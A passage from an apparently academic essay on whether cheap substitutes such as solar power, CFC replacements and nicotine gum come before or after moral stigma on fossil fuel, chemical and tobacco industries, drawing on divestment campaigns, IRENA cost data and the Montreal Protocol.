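Most of this evidence is what individuals told a researcher, and it doesn't show whether anyone shunned a firm. None of the meat experiments asked whether participants would turn down a job at a slaughterhouse company or want their university to refuse its money. This limitation is most serious for the evidence on solution aversion, where participants judged a scientific forecast and no firm was involved. The meat experiments go a little further, because Freitas-Groff and colleagues measured real donations and grocery choices and Harris asked about bans. But someone can support a ban on slaughterhouses without thinking worse of their owners.

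The divestment campaign provides better evidence about firms. Blondeel and colleagues found that investors who kept their fossil fuel shares felt compelled to explain why. By the test Finnemore and Sikkink applied to land mines, this means that a norm exists, even among those who break it. A public explanation is also harder to dismiss than an answer on a five-point scale.

Those investors, unlike the people in the experiments, could easily replace what they were asked to give up. If stigma reaches firms mainly through such third parties, it could spread while drivers still depend on gasoline. But some third parties also consider whether they can do without the product itself. Harvard had plenty of other shares to buy, yet its president cited the university's dependence on fossil fuels as a reason not to divest.

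## Falling renewable energy costs and the stigma on fossil fuels

Solar power is the standard example of a substitute that made a moral campaign possible. In 2010 it cost several times as much as coal power, and there was no organized movement urging investors to shun coal, oil and gas companies. By 2025 it was one of the cheapest sources of new electricity, and more than a thousand institutions had promised to sell their shares in those companies. If cheaper solar power made the campaign possible, its price should have fallen before the stigma spread, and the stigma should be strongest for the fuels that are easiest to replace.

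### How cheap renewable electricity became

Analysts compare power plants by their levelized cost, the average cost of each unit of electricity over a plant's lifetime, including construction, fuel and financing. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that promotes renewables, publishes these costs every year. In the latest edition, *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2025* by Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026), new solar power costs an average of $44 per megawatt-hour (slightly more than an average American home uses in a month), down 89% from about $400 in 2010. The cost of onshore wind power fell by 71% over the same period, from about $115 to $33. Large batteries that can supply power for four hours cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, 95% less than in 2010 and almost 30% less than in 2024.

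New coal plants in China, by comparison, produce electricity for $70 to $85 per megawatt-hour, and new gas plants worldwide for more than $100, according to pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026). Gas is much cheaper in some places, such as the United States, where power from a new plant costs about $53 even though a turbine shortage has roughly doubled construction costs. Renewable costs also vary, and China's many cheap projects lower the world average. Without China, the averages are $55 for solar and $51 for onshore wind. Even so, Dardour and colleagues estimate that more than 90% of the large renewable projects completed in 2025 produce power for less than the cheapest new fossil fuel plant in the same market.

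In 2010, solar power cost 414% more than the average fossil alternative, according to IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2023*, and 710% more than the cheapest one, according to IRENA's *Renewable Power Generation Costs in 2022*. Onshore wind cost 23% and 95% more, respectively. So solar was not yet a cheap substitute, but wind was close to one in places with good sites and some government support. By 2020, solar had fallen to the bottom of the price range for new fossil plants, according to IRENA's *Power Generation Costs 2020 Summary*.

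Levelized cost does not account for solar farms producing nothing at night. With enough batteries, solar farms in sunny regions could deliver steady power 95% of the time for $54 to $82 per megawatt-hour in 2025, down from more than $100 in 2020. Solar power that could replace a coal plant around the clock has therefore been competitive with new coal for only a few years, and only in sunny regions.

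These comparisons are also mostly between new plants. The owners of an existing coal plant have already paid for it, so they will keep running it as long as the electricity sells for more than it costs to produce. *No New Fossil Fuel Projects* (Muttitt, 2025) gives this as one reason to build a norm against new projects instead of trying to close old ones first. Cheap solar power helps a campaign against a proposed coal plant more than a campaign against one that has run for 20 years.

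### How the campaign spread

Students at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania began the divestment campaign in 2011 by asking the college to sell its coal shares. Blondeel and colleagues report that the students borrowed the tactic from the anti-apartheid campaign to start a debate and make the college take a moral position. By the spring of 2012 students on about 50 campuses had joined. That year Bill McKibben, an American environmental writer, took up the cause in *Rolling Stone*, and his organization, 350.org, carried it to other countries. The campaigners wanted investors to drop the 100 listed coal companies and the 100 listed oil and gas companies whose reserves would release the most carbon. The campaign targeted oil almost from the start, when hardly anyone drove an electric car.

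The first large successes came in 2014. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a foundation with historical ties to the oil industry, announced it would give up its fossil fuel investments. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, the largest in the world, started dropping companies that mined coal, burned it for power or extracted oil from tar sands. But many institutions refused to divest. Brown University was not convinced that the industry's harm outweighed its social and economic benefits, the kind of weighing the threshold model describes.

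More investors took an interest after 2015, when Mark Carney, then governor of the Bank of England, warned that climate change threatened the value of fossil fuel investments. In 2017 Britain and Canada launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose members commit to phasing out coal power. Most founding members used little coal, but Muttitt notes that the alliance grew to include Germany and the United States, which both use a lot.

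The United Nations climate conferences moved more slowly. At COP26 in Glasgow in 2021, governments singled out coal for the first time, but they settled for a "phasedown" of coal power after India objected to phasing it out. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, they agreed to "transition away from fossil fuels in energy systems". More than 80 countries wanted a roadmap for doing so at COP30 in Brazil in 2025, but the main decision did not mention fossil fuels. Colombia and the Netherlands called a separate conference for April 2026, for governments that wanted to go further.

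The table lists these events alongside the cost of new renewable power relative to the cheapest new fossil plant. The figures for 2010 and 2022 come from IRENA, those for 2024 come from Argus Media's *Most new renewable energy cheaper than fossils* (2025), and the entry for the mid-2010s is Green's judgment.

| Period | Cost of new renewables | Campaign and diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2012 | Solar 710% dearer, onshore wind 95% dearer (2010) | Swarthmore students' call; McKibben's article |
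| 2014–2017 | At least one renewable source competitive in many countries | First large divestments; Carney's warning; Powering Past Coal Alliance |
| 2021–2023 | Solar 29% cheaper, onshore wind 52% cheaper (2022) | COP26 wording on coal; COP28 wording on all fossil fuels |
| 2024–2026 | Solar 41% cheaper, onshore wind 53% cheaper (2024) | No mention of fossil fuels in the main COP30 decision; separate conference called |

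The campaign began before solar power was cheap in most markets, so cheap solar can't have started it. Green's history suggests that the trigger was the failure of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. The conference didn't produce a successor to the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that set emissions targets for rich countries, and some activists then decided to attack fossil fuels directly instead of waiting for another treaty.

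Starting a campaign isn't the same as stigmatizing an industry, though. Few large institutions acted before 2014, and the campaign did better once renewables were competitive in many countries. That order of events fits the strict reading, but it would look much the same if the campaign had simply needed a few years to recruit people. The last row of the table is also evidence against the strict reading as a guide to law, because the diplomacy stalled just when renewables were cheapest.

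### Green's three routes from cheap renewables to stigma

The most direct of Green's three routes is feasibility. A government can promise to close its coal plants only if it expects to supply electricity without them at a price voters will accept. Few governments could expect that in the 1990s and 2000s, because only a few countries, mainly Germany, Denmark and later China, were trying out wind and solar on any scale. By the mid-2010s many more governments could. IRENA's figures support this part of the argument well for electricity, but they don't cover planes or gas boilers.

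Green's point about plausibility is harder to check. To find a slogan such as "no new coal mines" plausible, people have to imagine a working economy without coal, which is easier if they have solar panels on the roof or pass a wind farm on the way to work. Green cites surveys showing growing public support for renewables, and research on places where social pressure encourages people to install solar panels. This is evidence that people like solar power, but not that they think worse of coal companies, since a homeowner may buy panels just to save money.

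His third route concerns how governments see their interests. As long as cutting emissions looked like a burden, governments faced a prisoner's dilemma, and nobody expected much without an enforceable treaty. If wind power is cheaper than coal and closing coal plants cleans the air, a government gains from cutting emissions whatever other governments do.

He describes other changes in the first half of the 2010s. China's construction boom was slowing, and smog had become a test of its government's legitimacy. In the United States, President Obama had started to regulate coal plants after Congress defeated his plan to cap emissions. These changes would have made an agreement at the 2015 Paris conference more likely even without cheaper solar panels, and Green doesn't try to separate their effects.

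Treating climate policy as an opportunity could even weaken the moral case against fossil fuels. A finance minister who replaces coal with solar power to save money doesn't need to think coal is wrong. The experiments on meat suggest a similar risk, since people who read about high-tech substitutes became slightly less opposed to animal farming. Green's account covers one period and doesn't compare countries with and without cheap renewables, so it can't show which effect is stronger.

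### Divestment and financial risk

According to Blondeel and colleagues, moral arguments worked mainly on churches, universities and other bodies with a mission beyond profit. Other investors began to listen when someone they trusted told them that fossil fuels were a financial risk. This explanation of the campaign's growth after 2015 does not rely on the price of solar panels.

The financial argument was older than Carney's speech. In November 2011 the Carbon Tracker Initiative, a think tank, published a report on "stranded assets", meaning reserves or power plants that lose their economic value sooner than their owners expected. If many companies own such assets, their shares are overpriced, which Carbon Tracker called a "carbon bubble". McKibben drew on the report in 2012, but investors took the idea seriously only when it came from a central banker. Goldman Sachs, HSBC and Citigroup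 later published reports on managing climate risk, and the insurers Axa and Allianz joined the institutions that had promised to divest.

Campaigners and officials in New York City combined moral and financial arguments for divestment. Hurricane Sandy, which flooded parts of the city in 2012, motivated local campaigners. They asked the city's pension funds to sell coal shares first, because the funds owned relatively few of them and coal's economic prospects were poor. The mayor agreed in 2015. In 2018 he announced that the funds, worth $193 billion, would begin selling their shares in companies that own fossil fuel reserves, citing both climate and financial reasons.

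Cheap renewables were only one source of this risk. A coal mine can lose its value because wind power undercuts it or because governments limit how much coal can be burned. Carney emphasized limits when he warned that companies could not burn all of their reserves, a warning that would hold at any price of solar power. However, limits worry investors only if they expect governments to enforce them, and a promise to give up coal is easier to believe when other electricity is affordable. A cheap substitute can therefore make the legal risk seem more serious even when nobody mentions the substitute.

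Renewables probably contributed to coal's poor prospects in New York, but gas was also replacing coal in American power plants. A campaign against coal could thus benefit from the growth of gas, even though gas is also a fossil fuel and the same campaigners wanted to phase it out.

In Norway the risk of owning oil and gas shares had little to do with renewables. In 2017 the central bank, which manages the sovereign wealth fund, advised selling the fund's holdings of those shares. The government adopted part of that advice in 2019 because Norway already earned so much from producing oil, and owning oil companies added to its exposure to the oil price. A government commission had advised against selling in 2018, also for financial reasons.

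Blondeel and colleagues are cautious about how far the financial argument spread. By their count, mission-driven bodies and governments made up almost 85% of the institutions that had promised to divest, so the campaign had won over only a minority of ordinary investors. They also found no systematic evidence that divestment had made it more expensive for fossil fuel companies to raise money. An investor who sells an oil company's shares may still lend to it.

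Investors who sell for financial reasons may not be stigmatizing anyone. *Taking away a “social licence”* (Blondeel, 2019) argues that divestment began as a challenge to the idea that investors should put profit first, and will probably spread furthest where it promises profit. Blondeel uses the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's term "passive revolution" for reforms that powerful groups adopt to keep the existing order largely intact. A fund that sells oil shares only because they look risky should buy them back when they look safe, while a fund that thinks owning them is shameful should not. The two kinds of fund are hard to tell apart until oil shares have done well for a long time. If cheap renewables encourage divestment mainly by making fossil fuels look risky, they may be producing more caution than stigma.

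### Why Harvard changed its mind

In 2013 Harvard rejected its students' call to divest from fossil fuels, but in 2021 it met most of their demands. Its president, Drew Faust, wrote in 2013 that the endowment was an economic resource, not a means of bringing about social or political change. She added that selling the shares would barely affect the companies, might lower the university's returns and would be inconsistent while everyone at Harvard relied on their products. In April 2017, after a five-year student campaign, Harvard announced a pause on new investments in coal, oil and gas but kept its existing ones.

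In September 2021 her successor, Lawrence Bacow, announced that the endowment had no direct investments in companies that explore for fossil fuels or develop new reserves, and would not make any. It still held some indirectly through private equity funds, which would run down over time. He said such investments were not prudent given the need to decarbonize the economy.

Harvard was still heating buildings with gas then, and its target for giving up fossil fuels was 2050. Faust's point about inconsistency was as true in 2021 as in 2013, but it no longer decided the matter. This counts against a simple version of the strict reading, in which an institution won't turn against an industry until it can do without the product.

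A subtler version of the argument is still plausible, in which people are willing to condemn what they still use if they can see a way to stop using it. In 2013 dependence on oil and gas could seem permanent, while by 2021 a university could set a date for ending it. When Bacow spoke of the need to decarbonize, he assumed this was possible. But students had also been campaigning for nearly a decade, and by 2019 half of Britain's educational institutions had promised to divest, which made refusing more awkward. Bacow's announcement doesn't show how much each of these mattered. He also gave a financial reason, as the pension funds did, so Harvard's decision may not have expressed moral disapproval at all.

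### Coal, oil, aviation fuel and gas heating

If substitutes help a stigma spread, coal power should be more stigmatized than oil, and oil more than jet fuel. The record fits this prediction for coal and oil. Stanford sold its coal shares in 2014 but refused in 2016 to sell its other fossil fuel shares, for reasons similar to Brown's. Norway's fund turned against coal about four years before the government moved against oil and gas. The government's decision affected only about 1.2% of the fund's shares and seemed to spare companies such as Shell and BP that also invest in renewables. The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance, whose core members promise to stop licensing new oil and gas production, dates from 2021, four years after the coal alliance.

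In *How International Relations Theory on Norm Cascades Can Inform the Politics of Climate Change*, Sikkink (2023), who developed the theory of norm cascades with Finnemore, thinks norms against coal may already be starting a cascade "for both ideational and material reasons". She notes that campaigners have persuaded international financial institutions to stop supporting coal plants.

Coal differs from oil in other ways that could explain this pattern. Burning it releases more carbon dioxide for the same energy, and its smoke harms people who live nearby. Finnemore and Sikkink hypothesize that norms spread well when an industry injures innocent people and the causal chain is short. Coal companies were also easier to divest from because many investors, as in New York, owned few of their shares. Coal would probably have become the most disreputable fossil fuel even if wind and solar power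 had stayed expensive, so the comparison supports the enabling reading but doesn't prove it.

Aviation fuel would make a better test, because burning it does harm however well solar panels work, and airlines have no cheap replacement. Low-carbon jet fuel costs several times as much as the ordinary kind, and batteries are too heavy for long flights. As the enabling reading would predict, jet fuel has no counterpart to the coal alliance among the best-known norms against fossil fuels. *Fuelling injustice* (Nazareth, Shawoo and colleagues, 2024) examines four of these norms, which call for phasing out coal power, phasing out oil and gas, ending public finance for fossil fuels and reforming subsidies. Only the coal norm singles out a particular use of a fossil fuel. Blondeel also mentions a norm for phasing out cars with combustion engines, but drivers, unlike airlines, can switch to electric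 models.

Flying has attracted some stigma anyway. Around 2018 Swedes began to talk about *flygskam*, or "flight shame", and some gave up flying. Many of them could take a train instead, at least within Europe, so flying did have a partial substitute. The stigma also fell more on passengers than on airlines or fuel companies, although commuters' dependence on oil was expected to protect users from stigma more than firms. This is probably because a holiday flight is easier to give up than a drive to work.

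Gas heating is harder to replace than coal power but easier to replace than aviation. A heat pump can replace a gas boiler in most homes, but it usually costs more to buy, and whether it saves money afterward depends on local gas and electricity prices. The household also has to arrange the work and live through it, whereas voters notice no such disruption when their electricity company replaces a coal plant. This may help explain why campaigners have had more success against coal plants than against boilers, but no study cited here compares the two.

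Differences between countries are harder to reconcile with the idea that cheap substitutes spread the norm. China has some of the cheapest solar power in the world, at $36 per megawatt-hour, and the cheapest onshore wind, at $27. Yet coal still produces nearly half its electricity, and Sikkink names China, India and the United States as powerful states that have not yet proved vulnerable to campaigns. India objected to the phase-out of coal at Glasgow, and by 2025 its solar power cost $35, the lowest price among the major markets Dardour and colleagues compare. Solar power cost $65 in Germany, which joined the coal alliance. Price alone doesn't decide which governments accept the norm. Fast-growing demand for electricity, large numbers of young coal plants and jobs in mining all make it harder to switch, even where solar power is cheap.

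In poorer countries, solar panels may be cheap while the loans to install them are expensive. Dardour and colleagues estimate that national conditions such as interest rates, inflation and default risk explain more than twice as much of the variation in financing costs as the choice of technology does. Almost all the cost of a solar farm comes before it produces anything, so solar may not be a cheap substitute for a government that has to borrow at high rates. Nazareth and colleagues found that much of the dispute over norms against fossil fuels concerns fairness, and that campaigners often state the norms without considering who will bear the costs. A rule against new coal plants is much harder to follow for a poor country that is still connecting people to the grid than for a rich one with low interest rates and flat electricity demand.

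## Whether cheap substitutes cause the stigma or result from it

Environmentalists helped make solar and wind power cheap by pressing governments to subsidize both when neither could compete with coal. The subsidies helped bring costs down, so some of the influence runs from campaigns to substitutes, consistent with the by-product reading. That influence is hard to measure in energy because dozens of countries took part and the shift to solar and wind is still under way. It is easier to trace in the campaign against chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. That campaign ended decades ago, and one company, DuPont, was at the center of it.

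### Who paid for cheap solar and wind power

For decades solar panels were too expensive for anything but special uses. *How Solar Energy Became Cheap*, a book by Gregory Nemet of the University of Wisconsin-Madison, describes a series of markets, starting with a satellite in the 1950s, each larger than the last and willing to pay less. In 1994 Japan began subsidizing rooftop panels, and the cost of an installation fell by more than 65% over the next decade, according to MacroPolo (2021), a think tank that studied China's economy.

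Germany's motives were more political. MacroPolo lists worries about energy security, distrust of nuclear power after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and growing environmentalism. In the early 1990s these led to a feed-in tariff, which gave producers of renewable electricity long-term contracts at more than the retail price. The government raised the tariff substantially in 2000 and 2004, and the German renewables market soon quadrupled. Denmark, which also had a strong anti-nuclear movement, was another early adopter of wind power.

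German demand "catalyzed the learning curve", as Nemet put it in the University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Plunging solar energy prices spell bright future for clean electricity*, meaning manufacturers got better at making panels as they made more of them. Chinese factories then refined production until solar could compete with coal. China later added its own price supports, which PBS Wisconsin credits with creating vast new markets.

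Activists did help create this substitute, but they were mostly not the ones who campaigned against fossil fuel companies. Germans who wanted an alternative to nuclear reactors weren't trying to disgrace oil companies, and both large tariff increases came years before the divestment movement began in 2011. Japan and China also wanted to build up their own manufacturers. The by-product reading is partly right about environmentalism in general, but the stigma on fossil fuel companies came too late to explain most of the fall in costs.

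### Building supporters before imposing restrictions

A subsidy for a substitute also gives some people a reason to defend it. Green notes that as German companies and institutions invested in renewables, they acquired an interest in protecting those investments. *Winning Coalitions for Climate Policy* (2015), by the political scientist Jonas Meckling and three colleagues, bases policy advice on this effect. Many economists would start with a price on carbon. According to *How to beat the climate crisis?* (2015), a University of California summary of the paper, Meckling and his colleagues would start with feed-in tariffs and similar measures, because these bring large benefits to a few well-organized firms, which will later support a carbon price.

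Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024), a post on an environmental law blog, argues that the first steps in climate policy are the hardest because a climate law threatens powerful industries from the start, while no strong interest group yet stands to gain from it. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) calls the remedy policy sequencing, in which a government works out what would block a stricter policy later and chooses its present policy to remove that obstacle. The paper uses Germany and California as examples. The Potsdam Institute's *Overcoming barriers for climate policy* applies the approach to German coal. The government would first order some plants to close, then raise the price of carbon in the following decade so that the closures had a lasting effect on emissions.

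The evidence for sequencing was mostly case studies until Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world’s largest emitters*, examined the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. They found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading to carbon pricing. This pattern doesn't prove that the early policies made the later ones possible, since governments may do the easy things first. A carbon price also charges companies for polluting without declaring them disreputable. The sequencing evidence therefore supports the enabling reading for laws, but we can learn little from it about stigma.

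### The aerosol boycott

CFCs didn't burn, weren't poisonous and cost little to make. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, air conditioners, foam and spray cans, and to clean electronics. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine is a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer would let more ultraviolet radiation reach the ground, causing more skin cancer.

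DuPont made more than half of America's CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reconstructs its decisions with help from company officials. In 1975 DuPont promised to stop production if credible research showed a significant threat, but it also warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the economy and employed more than 200,000 Americans. Without waiting for that research, Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced the same year that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, which put as much as 25% of DuPont's CFC business at risk. In March 1978 the federal government banned CFCs as spray propellants.

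Spray makers could replace CFCs without DuPont, which had no substitute ready. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, says that technical barriers to replacing CFC propellants were low, and that European companies that later switched to hydrocarbons found them cheaper than the chemical industry's own alternative. The first use of CFCs to be stigmatized was therefore also the easiest to replace, as the strict reading would predict. But European governments rejected a ban in the 1970s, and European producers kept selling CFCs for sprays, although hydrocarbons would have worked there too.

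### DuPont's research and why it lapsed

Refrigeration was a harder problem. DuPont began looking for substitutes only after the ozone warning, and spent about $70 million on the search in the second half of the 1970s. DuPont later said that by 1980 it had found several compounds that were environmentally safe and suitable for some uses, but Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that every candidate was too toxic or too expensive.

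*The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an essay by Edward Parson in Issues in Science and Technology, describes two 1979 studies of how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs. The Rand Corporation estimated at most 25% and the National Academy of Sciences at most 50%, whatever the country was willing to spend. Outsiders who wanted deeper cuts didn't have the technical knowledge to contradict the industry.

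Pressure to restrict CFCs then eased. Reports by the National Academy of Sciences in 1982 and 1983 lowered the predicted loss of ozone to between 2% and 4%, and the Reagan administration did not want to extend the rules. The public had lost interest once CFCs were gone from spray cans. DuPont stopped funding its research on substitutes. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, explained that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive". *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, says that the company suspended the work once Reagan took office. Either way, DuPont had candidates in the laboratory but no reason to sell them, so customers could not expect a substitute soon.

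### From the ozone hole to DuPont's promise

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring, much faster than anyone had predicted. Meanwhile, growing demand for refrigerators, car air conditioners and foam had offset the decline in CFC use in spray cans. Two DuPont scientists calculated in 1986 that continued growth in CFC production would cause significant ozone loss. The company then supported an international limit on CFC emissions. It said that neither the market nor regulation had given anyone an incentive to sell the alternatives, and that it believed they could be sold in volume in about five years with the right incentives.

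Maxwell and Briscoe say that the case for phasing out CFCs became much stronger once the industry conceded that substitutes were possible within five years. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC production over roughly a decade. At the time, there was no commercial replacement for the CFCs in most refrigerators.

DuPont also stood to profit from substitutes. Its main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s, partly because the loss of the spray business left American producers with too many factories. The company expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times the price, with fewer competitors. Customers would hardly notice the increase, because the chemical was a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But nobody would buy substitutes while the cheaper CFCs were still on sale, so DuPont needed governments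 to restrict CFCs.

In March 1988 a scientific panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, the company gave no final date but hoped to have alternatives for refrigeration within five years. Trade journals didn't expect the leading candidate, HFC-134a, to be in commercial production before 1993.

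Substitutes arrived faster than that. DuPont spent more than $30 million on CFC substitutes in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. Its researchers had filed 20 patents for new refrigerants by the end of 1989, and it sold the first of these products in 1991, according to ACHR News' *Still developing environmentally safer refrigerants*. In 1990 the Montreal Protocol's members agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

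Some customers found they didn't need a similar chemical. Electronics makers had called one CFC solvent essential, and chemical companies had said it would be especially hard to replace. Several manufacturers turned to other cleaning methods or redesigned the process so that circuit boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of the solvent fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992.

Campaigners even produced a substitute. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build ten refrigerators that ran on hydrocarbons, a technology that larger companies had rejected. By 1996 such refrigerators made up 90% of the German household market.

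Falkner disputes the common view that the treaty simply forced companies to invent substitutes. The same treaty applied to electronics and refrigeration, yet one industry moved quickly and the other slowly. He attributes the difference to the companies' own strategies and to how closely they worked with the chemical producers. Parson gives the rules more credit. He argues that the 50% cut frightened companies in countries that had already given up CFC sprays, because they now had to reduce uses where CFCs were harder to replace. These accounts are compatible, because the treaty gave companies a reason to look for substitutes but left them to decide which ones to pursue.

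The CFC case is good evidence that substitutes are a by-product of stigma, because DuPont began its research when regulation threatened, stopped when the threat receded and resumed when it returned. Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* instead emphasizes that progress on alternatives made political action easier long before 1987. This is true of spray cans, but action on refrigeration was helped mostly by a belief that chemists could develop alternatives.

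### Expected substitutes

Governments agreed to restrict CFCs in refrigeration before a substitute was available, when people only expected to have an affordable one by the time they had to give up CFCs. This case counts against the claim that a law needs an available substitute, but not against the claim that it needs an expected one.

The threshold model can include expectations. Suppose a product is worth 100 to an actor and a proposed ban would take effect in five years. The actor sees an 80% chance that a good substitute will be on sale by then. The actor would lose 15 with the substitute, including the cost of switching, and 100 without it. The expected loss is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 100 = 32, so the actor supports the ban if they value preventing the harm at 32 or more. With no prospect of a substitute, they would have to value it at 100 or more.

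If the ban applies only once a substitute exists, the threshold falls to 15, because the actor never has to go without. President George H. W. Bush attached this kind of condition in 1989, when he said the United States would phase out CFCs by 2000 "provided that safe substitutes are available". This condition is weak because the companies that would supply the substitute may also profit from delay. Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large corporations, called DuPont's 1988 promise mostly a public relations ploy because it had no timetable and depended on alternatives being available.

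The expectation of a substitute also has to be credible, and the industry itself is often the most credible judge. In 1979 the CFC industry's pessimism limited what independent experts thought possible, and in 1986 DuPont's five-year estimate helped the phase-out more than a campaigner's estimate could have. A substitute should therefore count as expected only if someone with the relevant knowledge said at the time what would replace the product and roughly when.

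Companies may face disapproval even before substitutes for their products are on sale. Greenpeace campaigned against Hoechst, Germany's largest CFC producer, in 1987 and 1988, before anyone sold the new refrigerants that replaced CFCs. In April 1989 Hoechst promised to stop producing CFCs by 1995, but activists still climbed cranes at its Frankfurt plant that summer.

Expectations about future prices may also explain how the divestment movement could start in 2011, when solar power still cost much more than coal. Solar's price was falling quickly, and campaigners could argue that it would keep falling. This explanation is plausible, but confirming it would take evidence of what students and trustees believed at the time.

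### Why a cheap substitute may not be enough

In 2025 and 2026 governments and oil companies retreated from climate commitments while renewable power was cheaper than ever. An American law of July 2025 cut short the tax credits for wind and solar, and in January 2026 the United States left the Paris Agreement for the second time. According to the theory of policy sequencing, companies and workers who benefit from subsidies should defend them, but the beneficiaries failed to save the credits. Gearino's *The Researcher Who Wrote the Book on How Solar Got Cheap* also describes growing local opposition to American solar projects and a campaign to portray solar as unreliable, although Nemet told Gearino that solar is more popular worldwide than fossil fuels, nuclear or wind.

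Oil companies also retreated from low-carbon energy. Seven large companies cut their low-carbon spending from about $24 billion in 2024 to $8.3 billion in 2025, according to a brokerage's estimate in IANS's *Oil majors reduce low‑carbon spending to invest in hydrocarbons* (2026). BP turned back toward oil and gas and considered selling its solar business. Norman's *BP braces for hit of up to $4.5bn* (2026) reports that BP expected to write off up to $4.5 billion as a result. In June 2026 the Norwegian company Equinor dropped its target of 10 to 12 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2030, according to Offshore Engineer's *Equinor Scales Back Renewable Capacity Target*. Equinor had once planned to spend half its investment budget on renewables in the 2030s, but now planned to spend 10% on its whole power business, including gas plants.

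One reason was the American and Israeli war on Iran. It disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and BP's profit more than doubled to $3.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, Asharq Al-Awsat reported. Scarcity makes oil more valuable to everyone who still depends on it, and cheap solar electricity can't fuel the cars, ships and planes already in use. Governments worried about supply had reason to want more oil and gas as well as more renewables.

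Customers can also buy the substitute without giving up the original. Equinor's chief executive, Anders Opedal, said all his European customers were investing in renewables and also signing long-term gas contracts, as relayed by the Russian-language outlet RTVI. "We are not replacing one business with another," he said of Equinor, though the company still expected to produce nearly four times as much electricity as in 2025, mainly from projects already under construction.

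The comparison with DuPont suggests a third reason, that a substitute that is cheap for buyers may be a poor business for the company that is supposed to switch to it. DuPont was replacing a product that earned little with one it could sell at several times the price, and it had a treaty to remove the cheaper competitor. The oil companies faced the reverse. Energy Musings' *Norway’s Equinor Joins The More Oil Group* (2026), by an industry commentator, says that Equinor was shedding renewables because their returns were low, while its oil and gas earned more and no treaty limited their production. Maxwell and Briscoe made a related point in 1997, warning that climate policy would be harder than ozone policy because its costs would fall on a concentrated group instead of spreading thinly across many industries.

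These companies abandoned their targets openly, so whatever stigma they faced wasn't enough to stop them. They may still doubt that demand for oil will last. By November 2026 the war had brought them near-record amounts of cash, yet Western producers were reluctant to spend much more on new production. Offshore Engineer's *Big Oil Pockets Near-Record Profits but Spending Restraint Signals Long-Term Doubts* (2026) takes this reluctance as a sign of long-term doubts. Companies that expect electric cars to reduce demand would behave this way, but so would companies that expect wartime prices to fall.

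## Quitting aids and the stigma on smoking

Tobacco allows a cleaner test than energy of whether substitutes come before stigma, because each medicine for quitting smoking went on sale in a known year, while solar power became cheap gradually. American doctors could first prescribe nicotine gum in 1984, 20 years after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. If people can't condemn a product until they have help giving it up, the reputation of cigarettes should have changed little in those 20 years.

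### Smoking before nicotine gum

The table shows the main events beside the share of American adults who smoked, using rounded figures from the federal National Health Interview Survey. Where the survey has no figure for the exact year, the figure for the nearest year is in brackets.

| Date | Event | Adults who smoked |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | Surgeon General's report on smoking and health | 42% (1965) |
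| 1973–1975 | Arizona and Minnesota restrict smoking in public places | 37% (1974) |
| 1981 | Japanese study finds more lung cancer among smokers' wives | 33% (1980) |
| 1984 | Nicotine gum on prescription | 32% (1983) |
| 1988 | Surgeon General's report calls nicotine addictive | 28% |
| 1992–1996 | Nicotine patch on prescription, then patch and gum without one | 25% (1995) |

Smoking began to fall after newspapers and television covered the 1964 Surgeon General's report. *The Global Research Neglect of Unassisted Smoking Cessation* (Chapman and MacKenzie, 2010) cites an estimate that Americans would otherwise have smoked 20 to 30% more per person in 1975. Apart from small warnings on packs from 1966, the country then had none of today's comprehensive tobacco control measures.

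The share of adults who smoked fell by slightly more than half a percentage point a year between 1965 and 1983, and at about the same pace in the 12 years after nicotine gum arrived. The later fall was faster in proportion to the number of smokers left, but indoor smoking bans and higher taxes were spreading at the same time, so the difference cannot be attributed to gum.

People may quit for their health without thinking any worse of smoking, so falling sales don't prove stigma. The tobacco companies' own documents are better evidence. In 1976 a British American Tobacco memorandum predicted that smoking would become "increasingly socially unacceptable". In 1984, when nicotine gum had barely reached American pharmacies, a Philip Morris official called the erosion of smoking's social acceptability the most important issue facing the industry, and guessed that even most smokers thought the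 habit undesirable.

Non-smokers had little reason to wait for quitting aids before condemning smoking. They were already a majority of American adults in 1965, and the claim that people don't condemn what they can't do without doesn't apply to people who never used the product. In the threshold model, cigarettes are worth nothing to non-smokers, so even a slight dislike of breathing smoke is enough for them to support a restriction. The evidence on passive smoking then made breathing other people's smoke look seriously harmful.

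The non-smokers' rights movement also made demands that smokers could meet without quitting. Under an office smoking ban, for example, an employee can still smoke outside. A defender of the strict reading could fairly call this a cheap substitute for smoking at a desk. The option of smoking elsewhere helps to explain why the early laws regulated places rather than sales, but it didn't help smokers who wanted to quit.

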